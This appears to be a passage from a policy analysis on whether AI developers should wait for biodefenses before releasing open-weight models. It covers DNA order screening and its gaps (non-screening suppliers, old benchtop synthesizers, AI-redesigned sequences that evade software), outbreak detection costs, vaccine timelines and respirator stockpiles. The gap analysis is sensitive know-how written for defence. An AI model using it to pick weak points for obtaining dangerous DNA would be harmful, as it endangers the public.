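Crediting a delay with the whole 0.85-point reduction is too generous, because part of the reduction comes from screening. We can't tell from the combined forecast of 0.4% how large that part is. Screening might bring the risk down to 0.4% even with open weights, in which case delaying another year would avert nothing once suppliers were screening properly, and a developer could publish. Or screening might do nothing unless weights were also closed, in which case the risk with open weights would stay at 1.25% even after the screening law came into force.

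The 0.4% figure is consistent with both extremes and everything between them. If screening alone reduced the risk to 0.8%, for example, delaying release for a year after that point would still lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points and prevent at least 400 expected deaths. A supporter of a readiness condition needs a forecast for strong defenses with open weights, but the 0.4% figure is for strong defenses with closed weights. It also excludes outbreak detection, respirators and far-UVC, so it can't show what the full set of defenses would achieve.

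Even the extreme case in which screening does nothing may overstate what a single developer can achieve by withholding its model. The survey's figures apply to a world where AI has already enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Withholding one model prevents that only if that model is the one that would have enabled them.

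## Screening of DNA synthesis orders

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to assume a set of safeguards, including a legal duty across the major economies for DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. That duty does not exist yet. At the end of 2026, many large suppliers screen voluntarily, and the United States has announced rules that apply only to buyers with federal research money. Governments have only begun to build the required screening that a developer might want to wait for before releasing a model.

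### How a supplier checks an order

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a company as a text file and receive the DNA by post. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that the company screens the order by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer looks suspicious. It then fills, delays or rejects the order.

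Software looks for stretches of the order that resemble genetic material from listed agents. A stretch linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin is called a sequence of concern. Many orders that contain one are innocent, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need parts of dangerous viruses, so the supplier has to find out who the customer is. At this stage, an American framework from 2024 expected suppliers to verify that the customer is legitimate, report orders that may not be legitimate, and keep records (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). In practice, an employee looks at the match and checks whether the customer belongs to a real institution that would have a use for that DNA.

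The cost of human review limits how sensitive the software can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers receive a million orders a year and ten of them are malicious. Software that catches 90% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce nine real warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to clear more than a thousand harmless orders for every malicious one they found. Checks on customers make this manageable, since most false alarms will be orders from universities and companies the supplier already knows.

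### Which attackers screening could stop

Active Site gave the novices in its laboratory trial their materials. Screening is aimed at novices who would have to obtain their own, which for many viruses would mean ordering DNA.

Screening does much less against a state program, which can own its synthesis equipment. It may also fail against someone who works in a virology laboratory and has a plausible reason to order dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues treat such insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification and monitoring. Other attackers may not need synthetic DNA at all. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio has started a program on these other routes. It will begin with companies that do laboratory work for hire,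 automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens and ready-made pieces of DNA (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

In August 2026, Steph Guerra's team at RAND published a strategy that treats screening as one layer among several. RAND (2026) groups its nine measures by what they do:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive AI systems.
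- One expands the screening of products and customers for materials that people could use to make biological weapons. Checks on DNA orders belong here.
- Three deter attacks through early warning, attribution (establishing who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs across companies, agencies and governments.

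RAND recommends this mixture because different attackers require different defenses. Cutting off materials and information may stop an individual with little money or expertise. A well-funded group can work around those barriers, so the aim is to make an attack more costly or the attackers more likely to be caught. The summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* says such groups may be "immune to access controls". Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND also counts public health preparedness as a deterrent. An attacker has less reason to release a virus if hospitals are likely to contain it.

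Open release weakens several of RAND's layers because managed access and monitoring both depend on the developer running the model. A person using an open bio-capable model might therefore meet no real obstacle until they tried to buy materials. The supplier would also have less information. RAND wants companies to pool signals that look harmless separately. The developer of a closed model could contribute a report of a worrying conversation, but nobody would have such a report about a private copy of an open model. Open models may therefore require stronger screening than closed ones.

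### Tests of suppliers and their software

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Kevin Esvelt, reported that they had ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers and that 36 had shipped them. The exercise tested the whole process, including the employees who decide whether to fill an order, and is the most direct evidence against assuming that voluntary screening works. However, it is dated, because the researchers placed their orders before any American funding rule took effect.

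Most other tests examine the software alone. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign some proteins so that screening software failed to recognize them. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers ran the tests entirely on computers and didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the *Science* paper appeared.

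This resembles the computer security practice that Kaufman admired and thought biology lacked. Screening is the only major biodefense that works this way, because much of it is software. But a system that passes a test today may fail it next year, and somebody has to pay for updates and check that suppliers install them.

AI models are likely to make such flaws easier to find. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark on which every AI agent tested outperformed the median expert at three kinds of task, including evading detection by screening software. Monrad and colleagues write that many current screening protocols may be inadequate without further patches because of what AI agents can now do. Defenders with access to the same agents can use them to look for flaws first.

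Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built a tool that judges an order as a whole. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that in their test it separated every concealed sequence from the safe ones without a false alarm. However, the researchers used their own test data, and even a small error rate would produce many errors across a million real orders. They have given the data to international standards bodies so that others can improve their screening.

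The software tests are more encouraging than the influenza exercise, but a patch helps only if the supplier runs the software and acts on its warnings. Making suppliers do both takes a legal requirement.

### The American rules

Suppliers began screening before any government required it. In 2009, leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how an executive order later made revised guidance a condition of federal research funding. The White House published the resulting framework in April 2024, and Rutgers University told its researchers that suppliers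 had to comply from April 26, 2025.

Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took much longer, and in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American lawmakers, still could not determine whether a replacement existed. The old framework had also scheduled a stricter standard for October 13, 2026, that would require suppliers to recognize sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

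The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, sets out the new policy's main requirements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards and test the software and the suppliers. The table compares the two sets of rules, with lengths in nucleotides, the individual letters of a genetic sequence. Benchtop synthesizers are machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory.

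| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their subrecipients |
| Shortest order to screen | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Certification, using screening tools that NIST has verified |
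| Time suppliers must keep records | 3 years | 8 years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturers should build in screening | The machine must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Start | April 2025 | In stages, with full force in October 2027 |

NIST's tests are the biggest improvement, because the influenza exercise suggests that a supplier's own assurance is unreliable. The penalties are also serious. A violation can immediately end a researcher's federal funding, bar them from receiving more for up to five years, and count against their whole institution. The lower length limit will catch more dangerous orders, but it will also give suppliers more false alarms to review, because short pieces of DNA also occur in harmless genes.

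NIST's duties depend on available funding, which the government has not guaranteed, and Drew Endy of Stanford University said that the agency has a lot to do in a short time, according to 王. A House bill, H.R. 3029, would authorize $5 million a year through 2030 for NIST's work on screening standards, according to congress.wiki, but it would not require anyone to screen orders.

A larger problem for the debate about open release is that the policy covers only federally funded buyers, and someone planning an attack in a rented laboratory probably has no federal grant. The policy restrains this person only if suppliers that need certification for their federally funded customers also choose to screen everyone else. NTI says that nothing requires them to do so, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to accept the cost. Esvelt hopes that companies will screen all customers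 anyway, but we won't know whether they do until NIST or someone else tests how suppliers treat private orders.

The policy also leaves out AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the policy makes suppliers and their customers responsible, but not necessarily model developers. A company could publish a biologically capable model the day before the rules take full effect without violating them.

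Covering private buyers would take an act of Congress, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). Two bipartisan bills would move toward that coverage. Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar sponsor the Senate version, and August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan sponsor the House version, which ChinaTalk describes as narrower. NTI wants Congress to combine the bills into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines selling to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules.

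Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) records that scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for it on June 3. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want a law, because responsible suppliers have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards, as the preamble to the new policy acknowledges.

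### Other countries and international standards

The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would make screening a legal duty in the European Union. It would apply to companies that sell synthetic DNA there, whoever funds the customer, so it would cover private buyers, whom the American policy does not. It creates no duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and buyers in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary.

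China matters more than either for coverage because, by ChinaTalk's count, it has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. ChinaTalk wants the US to raise screening in its AI talks with China and describes it as a safeguard that both countries still need to adopt. It thinks agreement is plausible because screening is narrow and fairly easy to verify, and costs AI developers almost nothing.

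In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for synthetic genes that includes biosecurity screening. ISO standards bind a company only when a law or a contract refers to them, so this one sets no date by which companies must comply, but it gives governments a common text to refer to.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American purchasing power to spread screening faster than diplomacy will. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will need certification, whatever its own government requires. Hopkins recommends aligning the American rules with ISO's to make this easier. The mechanism is plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier that sells only within its own country would have no such incentive, and an attacker would look for a supplier like that.

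### What the rules still miss

**Suppliers that do not screen.** ChinaTalk warns that one poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. RAND likewise found that several of its nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Tessa Alexanian, who now runs Sentinel's DNA program, spent several years building an open-source screening tool and persuading suppliers around the world to adopt it. Free software removes part of the cost of screening, but suppliers still have to pay people to review its warnings.

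**Benchtop synthesizers** make DNA in the laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the order. The new policy requires the machine itself to request authorization, but Gronvall is concerned that this applies only to new machines and that many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back the old machines. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their plan, and as far as they can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing them.

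**Unfamiliar sequences.** Comparing orders with a list of known sequences still does little against new agents. The Congressional Research Service cites NIST's view that current tools may be unable to detect some new sequences designed with AI. Screening by function is meant to solve this, but predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than comparing two sequences. That difficulty may be one reason the guidance was late.

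### What "in place" could mean

Sentinel Bio has proposed the clearest measurable conditions, with 2030 as the target:

- More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
- 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.
- An attacker cannot easily find out which providers might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

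The first two conditions allow more failures than they seem to. If exactly 80% of companies screened and 90% of those recognized a dangerous order, then

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of companies would catch it. An attacker choosing a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of picking one that didn't. An attacker who knew which companies failed to screen would face no obstacle at all, which is why Sentinel wants to keep that information from them.

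People need evidence that screening works before they agree to a model's release, but a published list of failing suppliers would show attackers where to order. Whoever judges whether screening is ready would probably have to publish overall results and keep the suppliers' names private.

If countries other than China agreed to require screening and all their suppliers complied, but no Chinese supplier screened, coverage would be about 66% of suppliers. To pass 80%, more than two-fifths of Chinese suppliers would have to screen too. Some may already do so voluntarily, but American and European law together could not guarantee coverage above 80%.

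For open release, a better measure would be the share of dangerous test orders that suppliers stop when the customer has no institutional affiliation, rather than the share of companies with a screening policy. If somebody repeated the influenza exercise with 38 randomly chosen suppliers and all of them refused, the failure rate among suppliers could still be almost 8% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that fewer than 1% fail would take about 300 test orders without a failure. Testers would also have to keep repeating the exercise, because software becomes outdated and suppliers enter and leave the market.

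Monrad and colleagues warn that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would shift their efforts elsewhere if it did. If a developer chose a fixed screening standard in 2026, suppliers might meet it in 2030, when it no longer gave much protection.

When screening would be in place depends on whose orders it must cover. For buyers with American federal funding, the date is October 11, 2027, if NIST finishes its work on time and no later administration changes the policy. That date is calculated from the 340-day phase-in that 王 reports. No law sets a date for all American suppliers. If Congress passed a bill in March 2027 and the Commerce Department used its full year, binding rules would arrive in March 2028, and suppliers would then need time to comply. For suppliers worldwide, the only date is Sentinel's target of 2030, which no government is legally required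 to meet.

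## Outbreak detection and vaccine development

When screening fails, the next chance to limit the harm comes after people have started catching the virus. How many more people catch it depends on how early someone notices the outbreak and how long the response takes.

Ordinary testing can miss a new virus. Hospital laboratories mostly use PCR, which looks for genetic sequences chosen in advance, so a virus that matches none of them gives a negative result. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this by reading all the genetic material in the sample. It produces short stretches of sequence, called reads, and software tries to identify the source of each one.

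The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now SecureBio's detection team, worries most about a "stealth" pathogen, such as a virus that behaves like HIV but spreads faster. Most of a country could catch it before anyone fell noticeably ill. If a virus instead put people in intensive care within a week, doctors would notice it much sooner, so sequencing would probably gain less time.

### How sequencing finds an unknown virus

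Nearly all the reads from a sewage sample come from harmless bacteria, so the software has to pick out the few that deserve attention. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth* distinguishes two ways of doing this. Static detection looks for suspicious features in the sequence itself. For example, a read might begin like a known human virus and continue with something that doesn't belong there, which suggests engineering. Dynamic detection looks for any sequence that becomes more common from week to week, and is more prone to errors caused by ordinary changes in the sewage.

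People then have to check what the software flags. SecureBio (2026) gives the flagged reads to frontier AI models, which settle the clear cases and have cut the human workload by about 80%. Viruses that resemble nothing known are still hard to detect. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) reports that only very small, mostly privately funded projects look for entirely novel engineered threats in wastewater. The method can in principle detect a wide range of viruses, but today's systems are better at finding altered versions of familiar ones.

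Detection depends as much on the choice of sample as on the software. One sewage sample covers hundreds of thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor, but it contains very little of any human virus. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites an experiment in which fewer than 0.6% of sequencing reads matched any virus, even after the researchers removed solids and bacteria. Most viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants.

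A nasal swab from someone with a respiratory virus contains plenty of it, but the team has to swab enough people to include someone infected. Jeff Kaufman, whose list of missing defenses began the argument for waiting, helped build a simulator to compare swabs with wastewater. *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* (Kaufman and Rice, 2024) projected that, on a budget of about $1 million a year, swabs would be roughly twice as sensitive as wastewater for a virus that sheds like the COVID-19 virus. Kaufman and Rice warn that they know many of the inputs only to within a factor of ten.

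Airports can provide swabs from passengers who volunteer and wastewater from aircraft toilets. They are a good place to detect a virus arriving from a country with little disease surveillance. If someone released a virus in Chicago, though, passengers arriving from abroad would carry it only after it had spread to other countries.

Hospitals and clinics can also sequence samples from patients who have tested negative for the usual infections. This finds a virus that makes people ill quickly, but would miss a stealth pathogen while its carriers felt well.

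### What an early alarm costs

The number of reads a site needs depends on how many people have caught the virus and how much of it reaches the sample. A simplified version of the calculation by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, is

*n* = *k* / (*a* × *c*).

Here *n* is the number of reads per week, *k* is the number of reads from the virus needed to raise an alarm, *c* is the percentage of people who have caught it so far, and *a* is the fraction of all reads that come from the virus in a week when 1% of people catch it. Grimm and colleagues mostly set *k* at 100. In one set of sewage data from California, *a* for the COVID-19 virus was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so an alarm at 1% infected takes

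100 / (2.4 × 10⁻⁷ × 1) ≈ 420 million

reads a week. In another data set *a* was about 600 times smaller, and the same alarm takes about 260 billion. Grimm and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences between sewers and between laboratory methods. The table gives their estimates of the yearly cost of finding a virus like this at one site, using each of three data sets.

| Sewage data | Alarm at 1% infected | Alarm at 0.01% infected |
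|---|---|---|
| Most favorable | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Intermediate | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Least favorable | $11.8 million | More than $1 billion |

In a city of a million people, an alarm that sounds once 1% of people have been infected comes after 10,000 infections, while one that sounds at 0.01% comes after 100, about 6.6 doublings earlier. The more sensitive system therefore gives 46 more days of warning if infections double every week, or 20 if they double every three days. With the most favorable sewage data, the added sensitivity costs an extra $1.84 million a year, or about $280,000 per doubling. With the least favorable, it would cost more than anyone would pay.

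Using molecular probes to target particular viruses before sequencing can cut the cost. With the most favorable data, this lowers the cost of an alarm at 0.01% to $69,100 a year. But the probes catch only the viruses chosen for the panel, and they may make the system worse at finding others, which metagenomics was meant to do.

A virus that sheds less is harder to detect. The Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated that three runs a week on one of the largest sequencing machines would typically be needed to flag a virus that sheds like influenza before 2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) received $3.03 million for a year of this monitoring. By then, the price of sequencing had fallen below $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of what the group had assumed two years earlier, so the same budget should eventually pay for earlier detection.

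These figures exclude the time needed to ship a sample, process it in the laboratory and analyse the data. Suppose infections double every three days and a site collects a sample when 0.1% of people have caught the virus. By the time the result arrives, about 2.5% will have caught it if the result takes 14 days, compared with 0.2% if it takes three. To make up for the 11-day difference by sequencing more, the site would need about 13 times as many reads.

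The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to speed up outbreak detection. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes a plan to cut detection time from 14 days to three within a year, mostly through better transport, automation and computing rather than new science. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models. It says that the grant can fund only detection and that its testing team has separate leadership and budgets.

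Early results from sewage monitoring are promising but hard to interpret. In CASPER, a network of laboratories that sequence American sewage, SecureBio's partners found measles from a single case in an area of more than a million people. SecureBio points out that nobody knows how many measles cases the network has missed, so this detection doesn't show that it would usually find one. In its fastest result yet, in March 2026, the network told a local health partner about measles seven days after taking the sample.

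### What is running now

The United States built its sewage surveillance during COVID-19 but has been cutting its funding. According to Adalja and colleagues, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from fiscal 2020 to 2025. That supported about 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population, as well as airport programs and research. The amount fell to $155 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October, the president requested $70 million, less than a fifth of the earlier level.

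The outlook for federal funding of wastewater surveillance changed several times during 2026. In February, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported that a new spending law seemed to have averted a crisis. In May, Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported that the money would run out unless Congress provided more. Many states had planned to keep testing without new federal money, but The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) identified a more immediate risk to over 100 sites that the company Verily tests for the CDC.

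Even at its largest, this network mainly tracked known diseases. Most of its sites use PCR and would miss a virus nobody had listed. Far fewer sites sequence everything. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* (2025) reports that CASPER sampled twenty cities in October 2025. By February 2026, Lungfish (2026), a group that reports its findings to health departments, was sequencing sewage from 30 sites in 11 states. SecureBio has also collected over 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston and plans to expand to three more cities. CBS News found that the CDC was testing aircraft wastewater at only four of the estimated 333 airports that receive international passengers.

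Britain has put more emphasis on testing patients. A London hospital trust piloted rapid metagenomic testing of people with severe respiratory infections, and in November 2024 the government announced that the testing would expand to as many as 30 National Health Service sites. Doctors use the results to choose treatments, so the program is useful even in years without a new virus. In the European Union, a wastewater law in force since January 2025 requires member states to monitor antimicrobial resistance in the sewage of large towns, but doesn't require them to look for unknown pathogens.

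### From alarm to decision

Detecting an outbreak protects people only if someone acts on the warning. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes a scenario in which sewage from three large American cities contains a respiratory virus that differs by 15% from known strains of influenza. The data are ready within 24 hours, and an AI system flags a possible new threat. Someone then has to decide whether the signal is laboratory contamination, harmless background or the start of a pandemic, but it isn't clear who would decide, what evidence they would need or what they would have the authority to do.

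A sensible next step would be to take more samples and design a PCR test for the new sequence, which is the quickest way to find out where the virus is and who has it. Health departments could then isolate the people who test positive. This might work with 100 infections in a city, but tracing the contacts of 10,000 infected people, most of whom feel well, would overwhelm almost any health department and leave officials mainly trying to slow the spread.

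The American system has gaps well before this point. Adalja and colleagues found surveillance programs with no connection to the local officials who would have to contain an outbreak, and airports whose results aren't routinely shared with the nearest city. They recommend explicit limits on the time from sample to result and from result to public health action. Without the second limit, a country could spend millions to get results 11 days sooner and then take 11 days longer to act on them.

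### How long a vaccine takes

Even the fastest vaccine programs in history are slow compared with an epidemic that doubles every week. Operation Warp Speed, which Amodei cited as a sign of how long defense takes, saved time by paying for several COVID-19 vaccines at once and manufacturing them before trials finished. The table shows days since the virus's genetic sequence was published.

| Date | Event | Day |
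|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese scientists' sequence of the virus becomes public | 0 |
| January 13, 2020 | Moderna and American government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 2 |
| March 16, 2020 | First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| May 15, 2020 | The government announces Operation Warp Speed | 125 |
| July 27, 2020 | Large final-stage trials begin | 198 |
| December 2, 2020 | Britain authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
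| December 11, 2020 | The United States authorizes it | 335 |
| May 25, 2021 | Half of American adults have had a full course | 500 |

Pfizer paid for its own development, though the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses in advance.

In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the World Health Organization declaring an international emergency. A vaccine counts as ready when it can receive initial authorization and be manufactured at scale. The target therefore excludes the time before anyone notices the virus and the time it takes to vaccinate people. In the United States, COVID-19 vaccination took 165 days to reach half of adults.

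The plan is to do most of the vaccine work before an outbreak. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for each family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic, so that they would only need to adapt one when a new virus from that family appeared. Trial sites and factories would already be under contract. This approach is reasonable for natural viruses, which usually belong to known families. It offers less protection against a virus designed to evade the immunity a prototype produces.

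Progress has been uneven. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission in yearly reports, has found that treatment development lags behind vaccine development. In August 2025 the American government wound down 22 projects worth almost $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer had produced quickly.

Without other precautions, even a vaccine that met the target would come too late. Suppose sequencing detects a virus when 0.01% of people have caught it, and infections double every week. Unchecked growth would reach everyone after 13.3 doublings, or 93 days. A real epidemic would slow as people became immune, but most of the infections would still happen before the first vaccinations. If precautions such as respirators stretched the doubling time to four weeks, the same growth would take about a year, and the vaccine could protect most people.

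### What AI could speed up

Designing the vaccine, the step that AI models seem best suited to, took two of the 335 days before American authorization, so doing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. The design went quickly because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which part of the virus to copy. AI could be more useful for a virus that lacks such earlier research, by suggesting which of its proteins a vaccine should target. It could also help develop prototype vaccines before an outbreak, find trial sites, and prepare the large amount of paperwork that regulators require.

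Trials are harder to shorten because researchers have to wait to see how people's bodies respond. Pfizer's two doses were 21 days apart, and the American regulator wanted half of the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after the second dose. Together, these waits take more than 80 days, not counting the time to recruit volunteers or run the smaller safety trials that come first. Meeting a 100-day target therefore requires regulators to accept less evidence at first, perhaps blood tests showing an immune response.

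Early detection can slow one part of a vaccine trial, the wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. Pfizer's final analysis relied on 170 cases of COVID-19 among its volunteers, 162 of them in the placebo group. In an outbreak that health departments had kept small, that many cases might take far longer to appear.

Software can find bottlenecks in a factory or plan deliveries, but people still have to build the factory, fill the vials and give the injections. OpenAI's biodefense plan acknowledges this by calling on governments to fund manufacturing capacity. Faster AI progress therefore speeds up readiness much less than it speeds up AI, and a developer shouldn't assume that its own model will make a vaccine available in time.

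### What a readiness condition could ask for

A condition on detection could set a maximum share of people infected when the alarm is raised, such as 0.1%, and a maximum delay, such as three days. Outsiders could test both by adding a harmless engineered sequence to sewage samples, in the amount that an outbreak of that size would produce, and seeing whether and how fast the system flagged it. SecureBio plans a similar test, in which contractors look for gaps that an attacker might exploit. Testers could also check whether a named official receives the warning and makes a decision within, say, two days.

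The most detailed American proposal is cheap by the standards of national defense. Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, asks for up to $100 million a year and two to three years to build the system. The main parts are:

- $44 million for nasal swabs at 20 airports, to detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travelers have caught it
- $10 million for aircraft wastewater at six airports, to detect a different range of pathogens before 0.04% of travelers have caught them
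- $26 million to sequence respiratory samples from patients who tested negative for known infections.

The percentages come from simulations and describe travelers rather than the public, so this system could still be slow to find an outbreak that started at home. Sewage monitoring would have to detect those outbreaks. Adalja and colleagues calculate that testing 1,000 sites twice a week with metagenomic sequencing would cost $52 million a year, or about $52,000 a site, if other programs can match the $500 per sample of one in Houston. For a virus like that of COVID-19, Grimm and colleagues' lowest estimate for an alarm by the time 1% of people had been infected was $144,000 without probes, and $69,100 with probes that already target the virus. At their prices, $52,000 would pay for an alarm at 1% only for a virus like norovirus, which spreads through feces and is abundant in sewage. A network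 could therefore meet a condition that only counted sites and still detect a respiratory virus too late.

An alarm at 0.01% would cost far more. Based on Grimm and colleagues' two more favorable data sets, a hundred sites would cost about $200 million to $790 million a year. If Congress funded a national system starting in October 2027 and building it took two to three years, the system would be working between late 2029 and late 2030. SecureBio says that robustly protecting a country will take significantly more money than its current grant.

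A condition on vaccines is harder to write. Inspectors could check that prototype vaccines exist for the main virus families, that trial sites have contracts and that factories have reserved capacity, but not that these preparations would produce a vaccine in 100 days. Testing that would require a new virus and thousands of volunteers at risk of catching it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which leads the mission's work on vaccines, asked for $3.5 billion for its program from 2022 to 2026, or about $700 million a year.

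## Protective equipment and far-UVC light

A vaccine that takes 100 days to make helps most people only if something slows the virus's spread in the meantime. Respirators and far-UVC lamps could both do this, whatever the virus is. An attacker might design a virus to evade a vaccine, a test or a screening list, but it would be much harder to design one that passes through a filter or withstands far-UVC. Far-UVC damages proteins and genetic material, which every virus contains. This is why advocates of broad-spectrum defense emphasize these two measures so heavily.

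### How much a respirator protects

A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 10, the wearer breathes in a tenth of what is in the air. The filter of a disposable N95 stops at least 95% of test particles, which would give a factor of at least 20 if all the air went through it. But some air leaks in around the edges, and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumes a factor of 10 for an N95 that fits properly. A surgical mask doesn't seal against the face, so OSHA doesn't count it as a respirator.

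An elastomeric half-mask is a reusable rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters. OSHA gives it a factor of 10 as well, but it may do better in practice. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) describes a meeting where one speaker modeled several pandemics and concluded that elastomerics protect better than N95s because less air leaks in at the sides. A powered respirator uses a battery-driven fan to blow filtered air into a hood or facepiece. OSHA's factors for these range from 25 to 1,000, depending on the design.

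The differences add up over a long pandemic. Suppose, with an invented number, that an unprotected worker has a 5% chance of infection on each shift, and that a respirator with factor *F* divides the dose by *F*. The chance of infection over 150 shifts is then

1 − 0.95^(150/*F*).

| Type | Protection factor | Infected within 150 shifts | Price | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable N95 | 10 | 54% | About $1 per mask | 5 years |
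| Elastomeric half-mask | 10 | 54% | $20 to $40 | 10 years, filters 5 |
| Powered respirator | 25 to 1,000 | 26% to under 1% | Perhaps $1,000 | Depends on the battery |

The first two prices and shelf lives come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. The price for powered respirators is a rough assumption based on Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables*, where a Veterans Health Administration doctor estimated that they would cost 20 to 30 times more to stockpile than any other type.

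The table flatters the powered respirator, because people take respirators off to eat and drink. A worker who wears one with a factor of 1,000 for only 90% of the exposure gets an overall factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 10.

Comfort therefore matters about as much as filtration. In a 2021 survey that Walker and colleagues cite, about half of healthcare workers preferred reusable respirators to N95s, and the most common complaint about elastomeric respirators was that they made it hard to communicate.

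### A stockpile for American essential workers

The United States has about 50 million essential workers, the people who keep hospitals, power, food and water going. In 2022 its Strategic National Stockpile held about 540 million N95s, which would last less than 11 days at one mask per worker per day. A 150-day supply would be 7.5 billion masks and cost $7.5 billion at a dollar each. The stockpile held about 7% of the masks needed for that supply.

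Healthcare workers may need more than one mask a day in a pandemic. *Numbers unmasked* (2008) reports that OSHA once proposed stockpiling 480 N95s for each healthcare worker for an influenza pandemic, or one elastomeric respirator with three filters at a sixth of the cost.

Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, estimated that reusable respirators for the essential workforce would come to 58 million units for 150 days, allowing for some loss and damage. It recommended that 90% be elastomerics and 10% powered units, for workers who can't wear a tight-fitting mask because of a beard, for example. Applying that mix to the 58 million gives

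- 52.2 million elastomerics at $20 to $40 each, or $1.0 billion to $2.1 billion
- 5.8 million powered units at $1,000 each, or $5.8 billion.

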